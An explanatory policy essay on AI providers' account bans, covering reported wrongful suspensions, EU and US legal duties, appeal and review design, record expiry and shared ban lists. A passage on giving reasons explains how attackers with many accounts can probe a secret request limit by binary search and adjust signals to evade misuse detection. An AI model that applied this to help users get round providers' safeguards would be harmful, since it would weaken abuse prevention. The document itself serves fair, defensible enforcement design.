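In the forum thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, several people reported losing their accounts between 24 and 26 June, including two who said OpenAI had approved them for cybersecurity work. Some said their appeals were rejected immediately, one within ten minutes. Another user said they got their account back with an apology, but on the free plan, even though they had paid on 7 June. Staff said they were investigating the bans.

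Anthropic seems to have made a similar mistake with a whole company. In April 2026 it suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, and later restored them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude, stopping 60 employees* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude shut down firm without explanation, claims CTO, and issues warning* reports that Belo's technology chief, Pato Molina, complained that Anthropic cited policy violations without naming the terms Belo had broken. Belo could appeal only through an online form.

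Wrongly suspending an organisation can cut off access for everyone who works there. If the evidence concerns one employee, the provider can suspend that employee and ask the firm to investigate. It should suspend everyone only if the evidence implicates the organisation itself, as with a company set up to resell access.

Linking accounts spreads mistakes in the same way. In November 2026, users reported another wave of OpenAI bans, though EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) described the reports as unverified. The Chinese news report *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (杨, 2026) lists bulk registrations and shared payment cards or devices among the main targets. Some users said OpenAI had banned them only because its system linked them to accounts it had already closed. OpenAI's support staff directed people to the appeal process without explaining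 the bans, according to 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026). If the users are right, a method that exposes fraud networks can also lead to bans for people who share a card for ordinary reasons, as flatmates might.

### What the law requires, and of whom

A wrongly banned user has more legal rights in the European Union than in the United States, but several of the EU rules cover only some services or some decisions.

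| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(c) | Anyone who supplies or uses an AI system to score people | No bad treatment in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to the conduct |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Anyone who makes significant decisions about people by automated means alone | Usually a human review, a chance to reply and a way to contest the decision |
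| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Services that store users' content | Specific reasons for restrictions based on that content, including any use of automation |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 20, 21 and 23 | Platforms that publish users' content, except small firms | Free complaints for six months, an outside dispute body, and a warning before suspending repeat posters of plainly illegal content |
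| US Constitution, due process clauses | Governments | Fair procedure before taking someone's liberty or property |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Agencies that report on consumers to others, and firms that use the reports | Notice of refusals, access to the file, and correction of errors |

The AI Act's ban on social scoring applies to private companies as well as governments. The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* define a score broadly enough to include a ranking or a label, and count someone's behaviour when using a service as social behaviour. An AI system that rates users' conduct over several months could therefore meet the first part of the definition of social scoring. Whether the ban applies would then depend on how the provider uses the score.

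Closing an account after repeated attempts to write malware would normally be lawful, because the Commission accepts that platforms may profile users for safety if the consequences are proportionate. Selling the user's score to landlords would probably be illegal, because a person's use of a chatbot has nothing to do with renting a flat. A lifelong ban for one clumsy question might also break the rule, because the punishment would be disproportionate.

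Rewards can also count, since favouring some people means treating others less well. But the Commission allows a shop to offer faster refunds to customers with good records as long as everyone else can still use the ordinary process. By analogy, a provider could give careful users a higher access tier if other users kept normal access.

The ban protects people, so it generally doesn't cover scores for models or the companies that provide them. However, it can cover a company's score that combines its employees' conduct and directly affects those employees. This could matter for schemes that cut off a whole university because of its researchers' conduct. Ordinary customer ratings are also normally exempt, because they only combine human opinions.

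Fines for breaking the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* had found no announced enforcement of the ban by early 2026.

The GDPR is likely to matter more often. Article 22 generally lets people refuse decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The main exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still offer a human review. Courts would have to decide whether losing an AI account is significant enough, and someone who earns a living with the tool would have a better case than a casual user.

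In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies strongly on it. A firm that scores AI users for many providers therefore could not avoid Article 22 simply by letting the providers make the final refusal. A 2025 case involved the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria and a customer who had been refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision about them.

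The Digital Services Act gives users the most detailed right to reasons, in Article 17, but covers AI services only in part. Its rules for platforms fit private chats badly because those aren't published, but they could apply where a service lets users publish what they make. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) acknowledges that some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act, without listing them. Article 17 covers only restrictions based on content the user supplied, so a ban for sharing a password or living in the wrong country seems to fall outside it. Where Article 20 applies, a platform can't leave decisions on complaints entirely to software.

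The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus. A draft compromise between member states dropped them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states announced their agreed position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations over the final text can't start until the European Parliament has settled its own position, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. For now, Article 22 applies as it stands.

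In the United States, the constitutional right to due process limits only governments. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a free speech case, the Supreme Court held that a private company running public-access television channels was not bound by the Constitution merely because it hosted other people's speech. A company can count as part of the government if officials compel its decision or take part in it. An organisation that failed the joint review for Anthropic's highest cyber tier could argue this, but US courts seldom accept the argument. Other users depend mainly on their contract, which often gives the provider wide discretion.

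Credit-reporting law might help more if providers began to share scores. It covers reports, including those on a person's character or general reputation, that an agency supplies to others for decisions about credit, insurance, employment and certain other transactions. A provider that scores its own customers and keeps the result to itself isn't such an agency, because the law excludes reports based only on a company's own dealings with the person. An organisation that collected bans from several providers and regularly supplied them to others might be one, although it isn't settled whether the law covers access to an AI model. If it does, a refused applicant could see the record and dispute it, and the agency would normally have 30 days to investigate. The agency would also have to drop most negative entries after seven years.

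### Giving reasons without teaching evasion

Explaining a ban can help people get around the rule behind it. If a provider tells a distiller that it closed an account for sending 900 requests a day from three countries, the distiller can open another and send 800 from one country. Detectors often combine many signals, so a user who isn't given a reason can't tell which one to change.

But attackers with many accounts can often learn the rule anyway. Suppose a provider closes every account that sends more than some secret number of requests a day, and the limit is below 1,024. An attacker can send 512 requests from one account, then 256 or 768 from another, depending on whether the first was closed, and will find the limit in ten tries. The networks behind the 24,000 fraudulent accounts at Anthropic had enough accounts for far more tries. An honest user with one account learns the limit only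 by losing the account. Keeping simple rules secret therefore hurts honest users more than organised attackers, although secrecy still helps with complicated rules that change often.

Providers can avoid much of the conflict by telling users what their account did without revealing how it was detected. A notice could state that the account asked for working code to break into a named hospital's network on 3 June, which term this broke, and whether a person made the decision. A guilty user would learn nothing new from this. An innocent user who is told only "policy violation" has no specific claim to answer, but with these details they could show a contract to test the hospital's security or explain that a thief had copied an API key.

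This approach works less well for linked accounts, because telling the user about the link may reveal how the provider found it. The provider could show part of the other account's email address and invite the user to prove that somebody else owns that account. It would not have to say whether it found the link through a payment card, a device or a pattern of traffic.

If even that reveals too much, an independent reviewer can see the full evidence on the user's behalf. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in the Dun & Bradstreet case, ruling that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. This is useful to someone refused credit, who may learn that paying off a loan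 would help. In misuse detection, it would show users how to avoid being caught, so a provider has a much better reason than a lender does to show such details only to a reviewer.

British courts have used secret evidence in terrorism cases, with security-cleared lawyers called special advocates representing the suspect. After seeing the evidence, an advocate generally can't discuss it with the suspect, and so may not learn of an innocent explanation. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that people under strict control orders must at least be told enough of the case against them to instruct their advocate. A banned user needs the same minimum, because a reviewer who knows about the suspicious requests but not the hospital's contract will uphold the ban.

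The reviewer must also be free to disagree with the provider. If the provider chooses and pays the reviewer, a reviewer who reverses many bans may lose the work. This pressure would be lower if several providers paid into a shared fund and an outside body appointed the reviewers. The provider could also publish how often it follows the reviewer's decisions.

### Which bans need a human decision

A provider could not easily have a person check every ban in advance. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and spending five minutes on each would have taken 950,000 hours, or about 950 people working full time. Spending fifteen minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals would have taken about 100 people. So a provider can feasibly have someone read every appeal properly, but it has to choose which bans to check beforehand.

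Many banned accounts were probably created in bulk an hour earlier, and banning one of those by mistake does little harm. A mistaken ban does much more harm if the account is old, paid for, or relied on by a whole organisation. If 2% of Anthropic's bans concerned such accounts (an illustrative figure), fewer than 60 people could spend fifteen minutes reviewing each one before banning it. The provider could still suspend an account temporarily if the danger were urgent.

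Human review only helps if the reviewer is willing to overrule the software. A reviewer who sees "99% certain" beside every case and has thirty seconds to decide will mostly agree with it. A provider can test for this by secretly adding cases it knows to be innocent. If reviewers ban half of them, the appeal process does little more than repeat the original decision.

### How long a bad record should count

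Innocent users collect false flags over time. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent users each month, and the provider closes any account with two flags. Over five years, it would close the accounts of about 1,700 of every million innocent users. If it required both flags to fall within twelve months, it would close about 600.

Expiry also helps people who have changed, and those who broke a rule that no longer exists. But if every entry expires after a year, a patient abuser can misuse a model once every 13 months and never have more than one entry on record. A provider can therefore delete minor entries after a year but keep records of confirmed attempts at serious harm for much longer. It should keep unconfirmed suspicions for the shortest time, because they are the most likely to be wrong.

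The Digital Services Act offers a useful model for weighing old misconduct. Before a platform suspends somebody for repeatedly posting illegal content, it must consider the number of violations, their share of everything the person posted, how serious they were and, where possible, what the person intended. It must also set a reasonable length for the suspension. These requirements make it harder to treat three violations in ten years the same as three in a week.

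### Sharing ban records between companies

A shared list of bans, like the one proposed for biology tools, would stop banned users from moving to another provider, at least where providers can tell that two accounts belong to the same person. Whitewashing would then require evading detection across the industry instead of at one company. Small providers would benefit most, because they see too little traffic to detect rare kinds of misuse.

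But a shared list makes each mistake more harmful. Suppose a million innocent people each have accounts with the same five providers, and each provider wrongly bans 0.1% of them, independently of the others. Without sharing, about 5,000 people lose one account, and almost all of them can still use the other four. If every provider enforces every other provider's bans, those 5,000 people lose access to all five.

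A rule that requires bans from two providers would shut out only about ten innocent people, but it would give an abuser one more chance at a second provider before losing the rest. Among a million users, 100 of them abusers, any two given providers using the detector from the start of this section would both flag about 90 abusers and one innocent person. Two independent flags are therefore strong evidence, although a single flag is usually wrong.

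The two decisions are independent only if the second provider investigates for itself. If it bans people because they are on the list, the record will show two bans, but the second adds no evidence. Even providers that investigate separately can make the same mistake, because a researcher who discusses malware all day will look suspicious to both. If the second provider wrongly flagged a tenth of the innocent users whom the first had flagged, both would have flagged about 100 innocent people and 90 abusers. A provider should treat a listed ban as a reason to look at a user more closely, and record whether its own decision rested on new evidence.

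The industry would also need a way to withdraw mistaken bans. If Anthropic had shared every ban immediately, the 42,000 it reversed in the first half of 2026 would have reached other companies before it corrected them. A downloaded list can still include a ban after it has been reversed, so providers should check the original entry each time they need it. Each entry should give the type of misconduct, the date, whether a person reviewed the ban and whether an appeal is pending. A provider could wait to share a ban until the time for an appeal has passed, unless the danger is urgent.

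Some people would also use a shared list to harm others. Someone who steals a rival's API key could use it to request help with an attack, and the rival might then lose access at every provider that uses the list. An entry based on a single burst of requests from an unfamiliar network deserves less weight than one based on months of conduct.

US banks have long used a system of this kind, ChexSystems, which collects reports of accounts closed for reasons such as unpaid overdrafts or suspected fraud. Other banks consult it when someone applies to open an account. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, people can see their file and dispute it. An AI version would need to offer the same rights even where the law didn't require them, since a person on the list might find no other provider willing to accept them.

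The list should also be narrow. It should cover confirmed attempts to build weapons or attack computer systems, which are few enough for a person to read each case before adding it. Bans for living in an unsupported country, sharing a password or missing an identity check don't belong on it, because they give other providers no reason to refuse someone.
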